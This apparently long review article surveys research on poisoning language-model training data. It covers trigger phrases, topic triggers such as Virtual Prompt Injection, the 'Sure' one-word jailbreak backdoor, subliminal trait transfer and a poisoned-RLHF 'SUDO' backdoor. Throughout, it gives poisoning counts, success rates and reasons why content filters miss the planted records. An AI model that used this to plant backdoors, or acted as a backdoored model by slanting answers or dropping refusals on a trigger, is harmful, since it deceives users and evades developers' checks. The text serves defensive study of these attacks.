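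More training on a different dataset did not remove the backdoor. Across twelve pairings of a poisoned dataset with a later one, the attack success rate ended between 74% and 100%. Xu and colleagues call the decrease insignificant, though in one pairing the rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9%. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, extended training on clean data almost erased the backdoor. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell what caused the different results.

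### Partial help from worked examples and preference training

Xu and colleagues found two ways to reduce the attack's success rate on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first was to include correctly solved examples in the prompt when using the model, two for each possible answer. They call these examples "demonstrations", but the model reads them in the prompt and does not train on them. The second was to start from the chat version of Llama 2, which had already been trained on people's rankings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

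| Llama 2 70B | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base model, solved examples in the prompt | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat model | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat model, solved examples in the prompt | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The attack success rates in the table fall in every column, but only one gets close to 10%. Solved examples are also hard to use as a general defence. They suit a tool that performs a single classification task, but a chat assistant doesn't know in advance what the user will ask.

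In the RLHF experiment, the poisoning came after the preference training, so the table shows that a chat model is harder to poison. A vendor's demonstrations normally come before any preference training, and the experiment did not test whether RLHF removes an existing backdoor.

### Choosing among correct examples

Two years later Kirci and Gursoy measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which correctly labelled texts to use. They planted triggers in 2% of the training data of four small classifiers, using three datasets and four kinds of trigger, 48 combinations in all. When they picked the texts at random, the average attack success rate was 42.2%. When they picked the texts whose correct label was assigned the lowest probability by a separate model, it rose to 67.7%. The gradient argument predicts such an improvement, because those texts have the largest 1 − p.

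The averages may overstate the gain. In six of the 48 combinations, random selection had a success rate of exactly zero, and the classifier's accuracy on clean text was 86.0% (on hate speech, where a clean model reached about 90%) or 49.9% (on film reviews with two possible answers). These classifiers appear to have learned to give the same answer to every text, which would mean that the training failed and not just the attack. Without those six combinations, the average for random selection rises to 48% while the average for the chosen texts stays at 68%, so the improvement is about 20 percentage points instead of 25.

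Kirci and Gursoy left large language models to future work. The nearest evidence on them comes from *Pick Your Poison* (2026), in which Muhamed, Diab and colleagues planted examples in the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. With the model, the clean data and the number of planted examples fixed, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they planted. The planted answers were incorrect, so a label check could have caught them. But most success rates in this field come from examples that researchers picked at random, and the range suggests that an attacker who chose the same number carefully could do better.

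It also complicates the finding that a roughly constant number of planted examples is enough regardless of dataset size. If the choice of examples can matter this much, a count measured with one set may not hold for another.

### Several triggers in one dataset

A vendor with access to the training data can plant more than one trigger phrase. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested whether several triggers would interfere with each other. They used Wan and colleagues' tasks with wrong labels, and trained three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They planted 150 examples for each of three trigger phrases, which was 3% of the training data per phrase and about 9% in total.

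Planting three triggers together barely changed how well each one worked. On Llama, "James Bond" had a success rate of 89.5% as the only trigger and 88.2% alongside the other two, and the other results were similarly close. The error rate for an unplanted phrase stayed at about 20%. So a developer who finds one trigger and removes its examples can't assume the dataset is clean.

The trigger also doesn't have to appear exactly as planted. When "James Bond" was the only trigger and 20 other words or word pieces separated the two names, the backdoor's success rate in Llama fell to 43.7%. The rate was still 86.4% in a model trained with two additional triggers that it represented internally in a similar way. Three dissimilar triggers gave only 45.7%, so the larger number of planted examples probably doesn't explain the higher rate. A search for one exact phrase could therefore miss inputs that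 set off the backdoor, even though these triggers are specific words, unlike triggers based on a subject that can be expressed in any words.

The same researchers tried to repair a poisoned model by retraining parts of it. They reset its feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, to their original values and retrained them on the same data without the planted examples. This lowered the attack's average success rate from 90.3% to 26.8%. Doing the same to the layer that turns words into numbers as well lowered it to 23.0%, about the same as retraining the whole model (22.6%). That second version still retrains 78% of the parameters, so the saving is modest. Both versions also require the developer to already be able to separate the planted examples from the rest, and a developer who can do that could retrain the whole model instead.

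### From classifiers to chat assistants

*The 'Sure' Trap* points out that researchers have studied correctly labelled poisoning mainly in classification. Classification suits the attack unusually well because every planted film review has the same one-word answer, so each example strengthens the same link between the phrase and that word. Demonstrations for a chat assistant are all different, and *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that open-ended questions have no ground-truth labels. A planted set of good answers would need something else in common, such as a tone or a recurring recommendation, and the 2023 experiments give little evidence of how many examples a model would need to learn that.

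Both 2023 papers made models produce free text in response to a trigger, but only by planting wrong answers. Wan and colleagues planted answers that repeated the trigger phrase. Xu and colleagues trained models to return either nothing or a fixed hostile sentence, and the hostile sentences had success rates above 90% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Xu and colleagues list open-ended generation among the questions that need more work.

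Later results suggest that triggers don't always affect free text the way they affect classification. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that a trigger can slant a model's open-ended answers about a subject, but that a positive slant was hard to produce. Wan and colleagues' classifiers had readily learned to treat a trigger as a sign of either positive or negative text, with a misclassification rate of 81% when "James Bond" was meant to signal a negative text. The attacker in the newer study also had much more control than a vendor would, because it was the company building the model and could poison as much of the data as it liked.

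The classification results apply most directly to models that still assign labels, such as assistants that users ask to classify text and classifiers that developers use to screen content. The reward model is similar, because a phrase it had learned to associate with good answers could raise the score it gives an answer, whatever else the answer contained.

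## A subject of conversation as the trigger

A developer who suspects a trigger phrase can search the training data for phrases that repeatedly appear with one kind of answer. This search is much less useful when the trigger is a topic, because people can raise a subject in many different words. The main experiment on topic triggers is in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023).

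### An instruction that the training data never shows

The attacker in Virtual Prompt Injection picks a subject and writes an instruction, for example to describe Joe Biden negatively. If the attack works, the model answers every question on the subject as though the user had added that instruction, and answers everything else normally. Let Xₜ be the set of prompts on the subject and p the hidden instruction. The backdoored model M should then behave like this:

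M(x) = the response to x followed by p, if x is in Xₜ

M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

Neither the instruction p nor any description of the subject Xₜ appears in the training data. Each planted record pairs an ordinary question on the subject with the answer another model gave when it received both the question and the instruction. The model being trained has to infer from these examples what the instruction was and which questions fall under the subject.

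Yan and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, a version of Meta's first Llama model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned on 52,002 prompt-answer pairs written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. For the planted examples, ChatGPT wrote the questions and text-davinci-003 wrote the slanted answers. The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and replaced 520 ordinary examples, 1% of the SFT data, with planted ones.

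The subjects were Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion. The researchers used a separate model for each subject and each direction of slant, and asked each model 200 new questions on its subject. ChatGPT classified the attitude in each answer as positive, neutral or negative, and GPT-4 scored the answer's quality from 1 to 10.

### How much the choice of prompts adds

Yan and colleagues also trained models in which only the prompts or only the answers came from the attack. The table gives the share of negative answers to the test questions.

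| SFT data | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca data | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| With on-subject prompts and honest answers | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| With random existing prompts and slanted answers (AutoPoison) | 10.5% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| With on-subject prompts and slanted answers | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |

Extra questions about a subject did almost nothing when the answers were honest, so the slant did not come from the additional attention alone.

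*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* presents AutoPoison, a method in which the attacker keeps existing prompts and replaces their answers. Neither of its original aims was limited to one subject. One was to make an assistant mention a brand in answers of all kinds, and the other was to make it refuse reasonable requests with plausible excuses. The researchers poisoned between 1% and 10% of a 52,000-example dataset. Of their three main models, the larger ones were more likely to mention the brand.

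In Yan and colleagues' comparison, AutoPoison represents a supplier that writes answers to whatever prompts the developer sends. When the supplier also chose the prompts, the share of negative answers rose by a further 34 percentage points on Biden, 37.5 on OpenAI and 10 on abortion. The total rise on abortion was 22 points, so more than half of it required no control over the prompts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AutoPoison as a method. An instruction about Biden can hardly affect the answer to an unrelated prompt, such as one about laundry, so most of its 520 records presumably taught the model little about him. But a supplier who couldn't control the prompts would have the same problem, since only seven prompts in the original Alpaca data mentioned Biden.

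Alpaca's rate of 44.5% is about what text-davinci-003, the model that wrote its planted answers, produced when openly told to be negative. Yan and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the test questions along with the instruction, and it answered negatively 44.0% of the time on Biden, 76.5% on OpenAI and 34.0% on abortion. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave no room for a slant, so the rate can be well below 100% even when the attack works.

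The clean Alpaca, given the same instruction explicitly, reached only 11.0%, 21.0% and 25.5%. Alpaca was evidently better at imitating examples of the instructed behavior than at following the instruction.

### Favourable slants and a later repeat

A favourable slant raised the share of positive answers from 82.5% to 93.0% on Biden and from 82.0% to 97.0% on OpenAI. Yan and colleagues point out that the clean model was already favourable on these subjects, which left little room for an increase. On abortion, where the clean model was less favourable, the share rose from 35.5% to 73.0%, a bigger change than the negative slant had produced.

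This seems to conflict with the finding by Das and colleagues that positive slants are hard to plant. They repeated the attack on the same three subjects with a chat version of Llama 2 and saw almost no positive change. The difference may be partly due to how they measured slant. They scored how negative each answer was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the clean model already averaged 0.13, so a shift from neutral to enthusiastic answers might barely change the score.

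Their negative results are closer to the original. When planted examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the average score rose to 0.25 on abortion, 0.45 on Biden and 0.51 on OpenAI, the same order as in 2023. Training on planted examples alone gave no higher scores. Yan and colleagues suspect abortion is the hardest of the three because the pretraining text contains so much discussion of it, whereas OpenAI was a fairly recent subject. Neither experiment tested that explanation.

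### What 26 examples can do, and what dilutes them

Planting 26 examples, or 0.05% of the SFT data, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%. The share reached 40% with 52 examples and stopped rising beyond 520.

Honest examples on the same subject weakened the attack. Yan and colleagues kept the number of planted examples at about 260 and added honest answers to other questions about Biden. The share of negative answers fell from 44.5% with no honest examples to 29.0% with about 130, 21.5% with 260 and 13.0% with 520.

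Adding clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but that data did not contain the trigger. When the trigger is a subject such as Biden, an honest answer about him directly contradicts a slanted one. A developer's protection therefore depends on how much honest data it has on that subject, and a supplier that writes all the prompts on the subject can make sure there is none.

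Yan and colleagues don't recommend adding honest examples as the main defence, because a developer would have to anticipate every subject an attacker might pick.

### How closely the behaviour keeps to its subject

The researchers also asked each poisoned model about nine related subjects. The model slanted against Biden gave negative answers about Kamala Harris 1.5% of the time, up from 0.0%, and about Donald Trump 36.0% of the time, up from 35.5%. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, where negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. Scores for answer quality on general prompts stayed within 0.1 of the clean model's. A developer could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong unless the tests included the targeted subject.

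The trigger can also be a type of task. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues planted 520 requests for Python programs, each paired with an answer containing a harmless extra line that printed a fixed message. The trained model included the line in 39.6% of its answers to 164 Python problems, but in only 3.0% of its answers about Java, another programming language. With AutoPoison, the line appeared in 0.0% of answers to the Python problems, so the effect depended on the choice of prompts. The extra line did not make the model worse at solving the problems.

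This behaviour was harder to teach than an opinion. It began to appear only at about 260 planted examples, perhaps because the inserted line was unrelated to the request and had no fixed place in the program. Clean Python examples also made it less frequent. With 260 planted examples, the rate was 29.3% without the 131 Python prompts already in Alpaca and 17.1% with them. Increasing the clean Python examples to about 520 cut it to 1.2%.

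Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, tested newer models with a type of writing task as the trigger. They taught 12 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to include a chosen item, such as a year or a place, in poems written to a given title. They added 10 planted examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. With the version of the attack that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 included the item in more than 70% of test poems. The average over all models and versions was 38.8%. On other tasks, the item appeared in about 0.5% of answers.

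None of the 1,000 ordinary examples asked for such a poem, so no clean examples weakened the effect of the planted ones. The result may not hold for a dataset that contains many clean poems.

### Size of the model

Larger models have mostly been more susceptible to a planted opinion, though the results are uneven. Yan and colleagues found little difference between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Alpaca models on negative slants, and the larger model was less likely to insert the line of code. To test still larger models, they used LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added parameters. Between the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter models, the share of negative answers rose from 33.0% to 40.5% on Biden and from 16.0% to 28.0% on abortion.

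Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the same subject without assuming an attacker. They imagined a company whose collection of news articles leans one way by accident. Between 25 and 100 of 5,000 training examples were hostile answers to questions about Biden, and the rest were passages from books. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, among OpenAI's most capable models at the time, came close to the maximum score for bias. (OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini.)

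Among 24 openly available models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones generally picked up more of the bias. The Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may have been unusually vulnerable.

### What a quality filter catches

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* describes its planted examples as hard to detect by manual inspection and leaves filtering to future work. It also calls them "clean-label", but it uses the term to mean only that the answers are grammatical and make sense as responses. That is a much lower standard than being correct, so a careful check of the answers could still find errors.

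A planted answer responds to the question plus an instruction that the record omits, so it may fit the visible question less well than an ordinary answer would. To filter out planted answers, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT score every training example for quality and kept only those above a threshold taken from AlpaGasus, an existing method for trimming Alpaca's data. This left about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples.

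The filter would have left about 92 of the 520 planted examples if it had treated them like the honest ones. The next table compares the number it actually left with the damage each instruction did to answers. The number left is calculated from the sizes and poisoning rates of the filtered datasets. The damage is the drop in text-davinci-003's quality score on the test questions when the researchers gave it the instruction openly.

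| Planted slant | Drop in quality (10-point scale) | Planted examples left, of 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 |
| Against Joe Biden | 2.1 | 14 |
| For OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 |
| Against abortion | 0.8 | 64 |
| For abortion | 0.6 | 83 |
| For Joe Biden | 0.6 | 106 |

The filter worked well where the slant made the answers noticeably worse. It also left only about six of the examples with the extra line of code. Where the slant did little damage, the filter was hardly better than chance. It did slightly worse than chance on the favourable answers about Biden, raising their poisoning rate from 1% to 1.14% because it discarded a larger share of the clean examples than of the planted ones.

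The Biden case is the less worrying of the two failures because text-davinci-003 already answered 86.5% of the Biden questions favourably without any instruction. The instruction therefore changed few answers, leaving little for the filter to catch and little for the attacker to gain. On abortion, the favourable slant doubled the share of positive answers and lowered quality by only 0.6 points.

Yan and colleagues retrained the models on the filtered data. The slants against Biden, against OpenAI and for OpenAI all fell to about the level of a clean model, as did the inserted code. The other three slants weakened but did not disappear. The claim that checks cannot catch this attack is therefore too strong, although the filter that caught it also removed more than four fifths of the honest data.

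This kind of label check relies on a mismatch between question and answer, so an attack without one is harder to filter. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) planted matching questions and answers to make a model leak other people's training data. Their best filter had an F1 score of only 0.378, where 1 would mean finding every planted example with no false alarms.

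Yan and colleagues also tried adding a request for accurate, unbiased answers to every prompt, without changing the poisoned model. This had almost no effect on Alpaca's slants. It reduced a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%.

### Triggers in natural wording

Some planted prompts are easy to spot because of their odd wording. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used an AI agent to write triggers that fit naturally into a request, along with the prompts and answers around them. In one test, the planted behaviour was to recommend a particular restaurant chain whenever the prompt contained an everyday phrase about food. The trigger is still a specific phrase, but users might well type it when discussing food.

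When asked to pick out suspicious prompts, GPT-4 flagged nearly all of those with a rare word as the trigger, 40–70% of those from two subtler designs, and 5–8% of those with natural wording. One of the subtler designs is called Virtual Prompt Injection, but the 40–70% rate is a poor guide to how easily GPT-4 would spot the prompts in the 2023 experiment. Li and colleagues attribute the detections to strange words and awkward insertions, which ordinary questions about Biden would not contain.

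The attack worked about as well with natural wording as with more conspicuous designs. With 200 planted examples added to 1,000 clean ones, its success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 96.3%, compared with 94.7% to 98.7% for the conspicuous designs. With 10 planted examples, the rate was 60.7%. Li and colleagues call 200 planted examples a 20% poisoning rate, but they make up about 17% of the combined dataset.

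Li and colleagues also conclude that these backdoors are harder to remove, but their results only partly support this. After each of four repair methods, including further fine-tuning, the restaurant recommendation still appeared in 71% to 90% of triggered answers. The rates for the conspicuous designs were 66% to 86%, so those were also hard to remove. In a separate test, a model that reviewed scientific papers had learned to recommend acceptance after a trigger sentence. The trigger worked 56% of the time at the highest poisoning rate tested, and further fine-tuning reduced its success rate to zero.

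GPT-4's low detection rate also applies only to the prompts. Natural wording hides the trigger from someone reading the prompt, but it doesn't improve the answer. A reviewer who asked whether the answer suited the user's request could still find a recommendation for the same restaurant chain out of place.

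## Demonstrations with no harmful text

In the topic experiments, a careful reviewer could object to most of the planted answers because they were slanted or contained something out of place. In 2025, two research groups tried to plant a backdoor in a chat model using only harmless answers. The backdoored model was meant to keep refusing harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger.

Earlier attackers had planted openly harmful answers, which are easy to notice. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, repeated five such attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The trained models gave harmful answers to 64% to 75% of harmful test questions with the trigger and 66% to 73% without it. The planted answers had weakened the models' refusals in general, which a routine safety test would have shown. When the researchers screened the data with DuoGuard,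 a program that detects harmful content, before training, attack success rates fell to between 1% and 17%.

### A one-word answer to harmful questions

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li assume an attacker, such as a contractor or an annotator, who can add a few records to the SFT data but can't touch the model or the training process. Each planted prompt is a harmful question with an arbitrary word added, and its demonstration is the single word "Sure". The data also contain an equal number of harmful questions without the added word, each answered with an ordinary refusal. Harmless instructions make up the rest.

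The researchers fine-tuned two Llama 3 chat models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records, 5 to 250 of which were planted. They then asked each model 100 new harmful questions that it had refused before fine-tuning, both with and without the trigger, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were safe.

Once the data contained about 50 planted records, the Llama models began nearly every answer to a triggered question with "Sure". In 60% to 80% of cases they went on to give harmful content, although no training record contained any. Without the trigger, the 1-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers less than 15% of the time. It had refused all of these questions before the training, so the training slightly weakened its refusals even without the trigger.

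The threshold stayed near 50 records for both models and all dataset sizes, much like the near-constant counts Souly and colleagues found. Fifty records are 5% of the smallest SFT dataset and 0.5% of the largest, so the paper's description of the poisoning rate as below 1% holds only for the larger datasets.

When trained with more than about 50 planted records, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered almost every triggered question with "Sure", but it stopped after that word, so the attack success rate was close to zero. After training on 1,000 records, about 15% of its answers were unsafe without the trigger, and a smaller share were unsafe with it.

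Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's more extensive safety training taught it to separate agreeing to a request from carrying it out. A simpler possibility is that GPT-3.5 imitated the planted demonstrations, which all end after "Sure", more exactly than the Llama models did. OpenAI's fine-tuning service also uses its own training settings, so the difference is hard to attribute to safety training.

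### Testing "Sure" as a switch

The researchers' explanation for the Llama results is that "Sure" works like a switch. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. After "Sure", the likeliest continuation is the help that the user asked for. If nearly every answer to a triggered question begins with "Sure", then for harmful questions

P(harmful | trigger) ≈ P("Sure" | trigger) × P(harmful | trigger, "Sure")

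The planted records train the models only on the opening word, so they directly raise only the probability that a response to the trigger begins with "Sure". Above the threshold, that probability is close to 1 for all three models. When a response does begin with "Sure", the probability that harmful content follows is about 0.6 to 0.8 for the Llama models and about 0 for GPT-3.5.

Tan and colleagues removed all the harmful questions from the training data and attached the trigger and the answer "Sure" to harmless questions instead. The models still learned to reply "Sure" to the trigger, though this now took about 150 planted records. The 1-billion-parameter Llama gave harmful answers to about 20% of harmful questions with the trigger, compared with about 5% of those without it. GPT-3.5's rate remained near zero.

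The paper concludes that the switch can form from harmless data alone. The fourfold increase suggests that something carries over from harmless questions to harmful ones. But the word "Sure" can't be the whole explanation, because the small Llama almost always began with it in both experiments, yet the chance that harmful content followed fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 when the harmful questions were removed. Perhaps the model had learned from those questions that the trigger changes which requests it should accept.

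The researchers also did not test any one-word answer other than "Sure". Training on a neutral word would have helped to show whether the meaning of "Sure" matters or whether any short, fixed reply would have disrupted the refusals. They did not look inside the models for a mechanism either, so "switch" describes only the models' behaviour.

### Harmless questions with harmless answers

Kong and colleagues used only harmless questions in their planted records. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 500 examples, 50 of them planted, and tested the models on 120 harmful questions. In one version, the planted records taught the model only to open with "Sure". The full version paired the questions with complete, useful answers.

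The table gives the attack success rates according to two judges. One was GPT-4o, and the other applied fixed rules.

| Model | "Sure" alone, GPT-4o | Full version, GPT-4o | "Sure" alone, fixed rules | Full version, fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8% | 79.2% | 30.0% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 80.8% | 99.2% |
| InternLM3 8B | 10.8% | 73.3% | 17.5% | 96.7% |

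With GPT-4o as the judge, "Sure" alone had only a small effect. The models often began by agreeing and then refused, which is further evidence that the word doesn't act as a simple switch. The judges disagreed most about GLM-4, probably because an answer can avoid the usual wording of a refusal without containing anything harmful. An attack success rate above 80% may therefore mean little unless the judge evaluates the text after the opening.

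The attack worked better when the planted answers were fuller and shared a common form, and when the researchers optimised the trigger by computer. Without the trigger, the models gave harmful answers 3% to 12% of the time. Adding ordinary refusals of harmful questions to the training data didn't stop the attack, which still succeeded on 75% to 83% of triggered questions.

These answers are correct as well as harmless, so the planted records are clean-label poisoning in a chat assistant, which the classification experiments had barely tested. But the conditions favoured the attacker. The planted records made up 10% of the SFT data, and the models trained on them 20 times, whereas the Llama models in *The 'Sure' Trap* trained on theirs once. The attack was weaker at lower poisoning rates. Kong and colleagues did not test larger datasets, so their results don't show whether 50 such records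 would have an effect among tens of thousands.

### Content filters and policy reviews

Both papers present their planted data as hard to detect, mainly because it would pass a content filter, which estimates whether a piece of text is harmful. In a policy review, a reviewer checks whether an answer is the one the developer's rules require for that question. The word "Sure" is harmless in itself, but in reply to a request for help with a crime it is an offer to help, so a reviewer who knows the refusal policy should reject it.

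| Planted record | Content filter on the answer | Policy review of the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question, harmful answer | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Harmful question, "Sure" | Passes it | Rejects it |
| Harmless question, "Sure" | Passes it | Rejects it only if the rules also require a useful answer |
| Harmless question, useful answer | Passes it | Passes it |

Kong and colleagues tested their attack against a strict filter, with DuoGuard set to remove any example with an estimated risk above 5%, and it still succeeded 69% to 87% of the time. *The 'Sure' Trap* reports no test with a filter or human reviewers, and its argument is based on the assumption that the filter checks only the answers.

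A filter that also checked the questions would probably flag the planted records in that experiment. It would flag the ordinary refusals too, so discarding everything it flagged would remove examples a developer needs to teach the model what to refuse. Reading the answers to the flagged questions would reveal the problem, because about half the harmful questions in the datasets that Tan and colleagues built had "Sure" as their answer.

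If 50 of 10,000 records are planted, reviewers who read a random 1,000 should expect to see about five. But a one-word answer can look like the work of a careless or hurried contractor. If the reviewers delete the five and move on, 45 remain, close to the number that was enough in the experiment. The review protects the model only if somebody asks why several dangerous questions have the same odd answer.

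The records that Kong and colleagues planted are harder to fault. Each pairs a harmless question with a useful answer, so a policy review has no reason to reject it. A reviewer could still see the trigger in the prompt, which the paper acknowledges is longer than its designers would like, and the form the answers share, but a label check doesn't test for either.

### Demonstrations from a model with a hidden leaning

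A demonstration can also affect a model when neither the question nor the answer contains a visible pattern. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this effect subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that referred to the trait. They then trained a "student", the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. After training, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

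Cloud and colleagues also passed on broadly harmful behaviour in this way. Neither student acquired a backdoor trigger. The owl student's preference was a general trait, so a developer who thought to ask about animals could find it.

The original experiment worked only when teacher and student started from the same trained network, called a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction about owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, because of connections inside the network that have no meaning to a person. The student has the same connections, so learning to write those numbers also moves it towards owls.

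Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could pass on a preference through ordinary prose, which vendors sell more often than number sequences. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. They instructed the teacher to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects many times each. A second model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

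A student trained on paraphrases from a teacher that loved dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased sentences insulting them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although a reader judging those records by their content would have expected it to fall.

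Ordinary question-and-answer data can also pass a skill from one model to another. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a student model on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the student was trained instead on answers from the teacher before it had learned to count letters, its accuracy was 26.6%.

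The need for a shared base model limits the danger from vendors. A worker who drafts demonstrations with another company's chatbot is unlikely to pass on much in this way. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on answers from a version of that same model, whether the developer's staff or a vendor produced them. To exploit the effect deliberately, a vendor would generally need the base model that the developer was about to train, which is easy to get if it is openly available but much harder if it is unreleased.

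### How reliably traits transfer

The effect is real, but later experiments suggest it is less dependable than it appeared from the owl result. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method produced a meaningful preference in only one of four models and failed to pass on a more complex leaning, the belief that AI is superior to humans.

The effect also depends on the surrounding text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a student that had learned to prefer wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standing instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% when that instruction was missing. The original model named them in 8.9%. A developer that changes this instruction between training and release might therefore remove most of the effect without knowing it existed.

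The paper also concludes, as its title says, that the effect comes from using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that full fine-tuning can produce it too. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest version of LoRA and 3% of the time with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Purchased data that does no harm in a small trial could therefore do harm in a larger training run.

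Feng and colleagues also found that the shared-base condition does not always hold. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from zero in 1,000 before.

A trigger can sometimes pass between models too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained on number sequences generated by the teacher then answered in French on 23.5% of questions with women's names and 0.0% of those with men's names. But this student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, which a vendor delivering finished text would not supply. A variant that used only the text needed 4.5 million sequences and a different kind of teacher.

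In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference between different model families through ordinary answers to instructions, and in some cases tied it to a trigger. The AI filters they tried did not stop it. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and AI judges could often identify. When Feng and colleagues checked data favouring Catholicism themselves, about one record in 200 contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". After they regenerated the data and filtered it with a different AI judge, the student model named Catholicism about half as often, though they ran this comparison only once.

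## Preference data in which one person writes the prompt and ranks the answers

Preference data usually gives a supplier less control than demonstrations do, because the model being trained writes both answers and the annotator only picks one. But an annotator who also writes the prompt, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, can put a trigger in it and then pick whichever answer suits the attack. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*.

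### A secret word and a reversed choice

In this scenario, a malicious annotator writes a prompt that asks for something harmful, adds a secret word, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. Honest annotators mark the safer answer. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can add it to a request and get an answer the assistant would otherwise refuse to give.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this with the harmlessness part of Anthropic's published dataset, which has about 42,500 comparisons. In a share of the records, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They wanted a reward model that scores answers normally without the word and reverses its verdict with it:

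r(x, y_safe) > r(x, y_harmful)

r(x + trigger, y_harmful) > r(x + trigger, y_safe)

Here x is a prompt, r is the score, and y_safe and y_harmful are the two answers.

### What the annotator gains by writing the prompt

Writing the prompt gets the trigger into the data. A person who only ranked answers could reverse as many choices as they liked, but the reversed choices would have no secret word in common, so the model would have nothing to associate them with. (A ranker could still single out a subject that other people's prompts already covered.)

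Anthropic's procedure also reused the comparison prompts in PPO, so the assistant is trained on prompts that contain the trigger word. When it gives a harmful answer to one of these prompts, the poisoned reward model scores the answer highly, and PPO makes such answers more likely. If the word never appeared in the PPO prompts, the assistant would not be trained on the reward model's response to it.

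### From the reward model to the assistant

The reward model was easy to poison. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version, which is the share of test pairs in which it scored the safer answer higher.

| Planted share of the comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
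| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, or 212 in total, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than not when the trigger was present. At 10%, the trigger reversed the model's preferences almost completely, bringing its accuracy close to the roughly 27% that an exact reversal of the clean model's choices would produce. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so an ordinary test would not have detected the problem. Results were similar for a reward model with 13 billion parameters.

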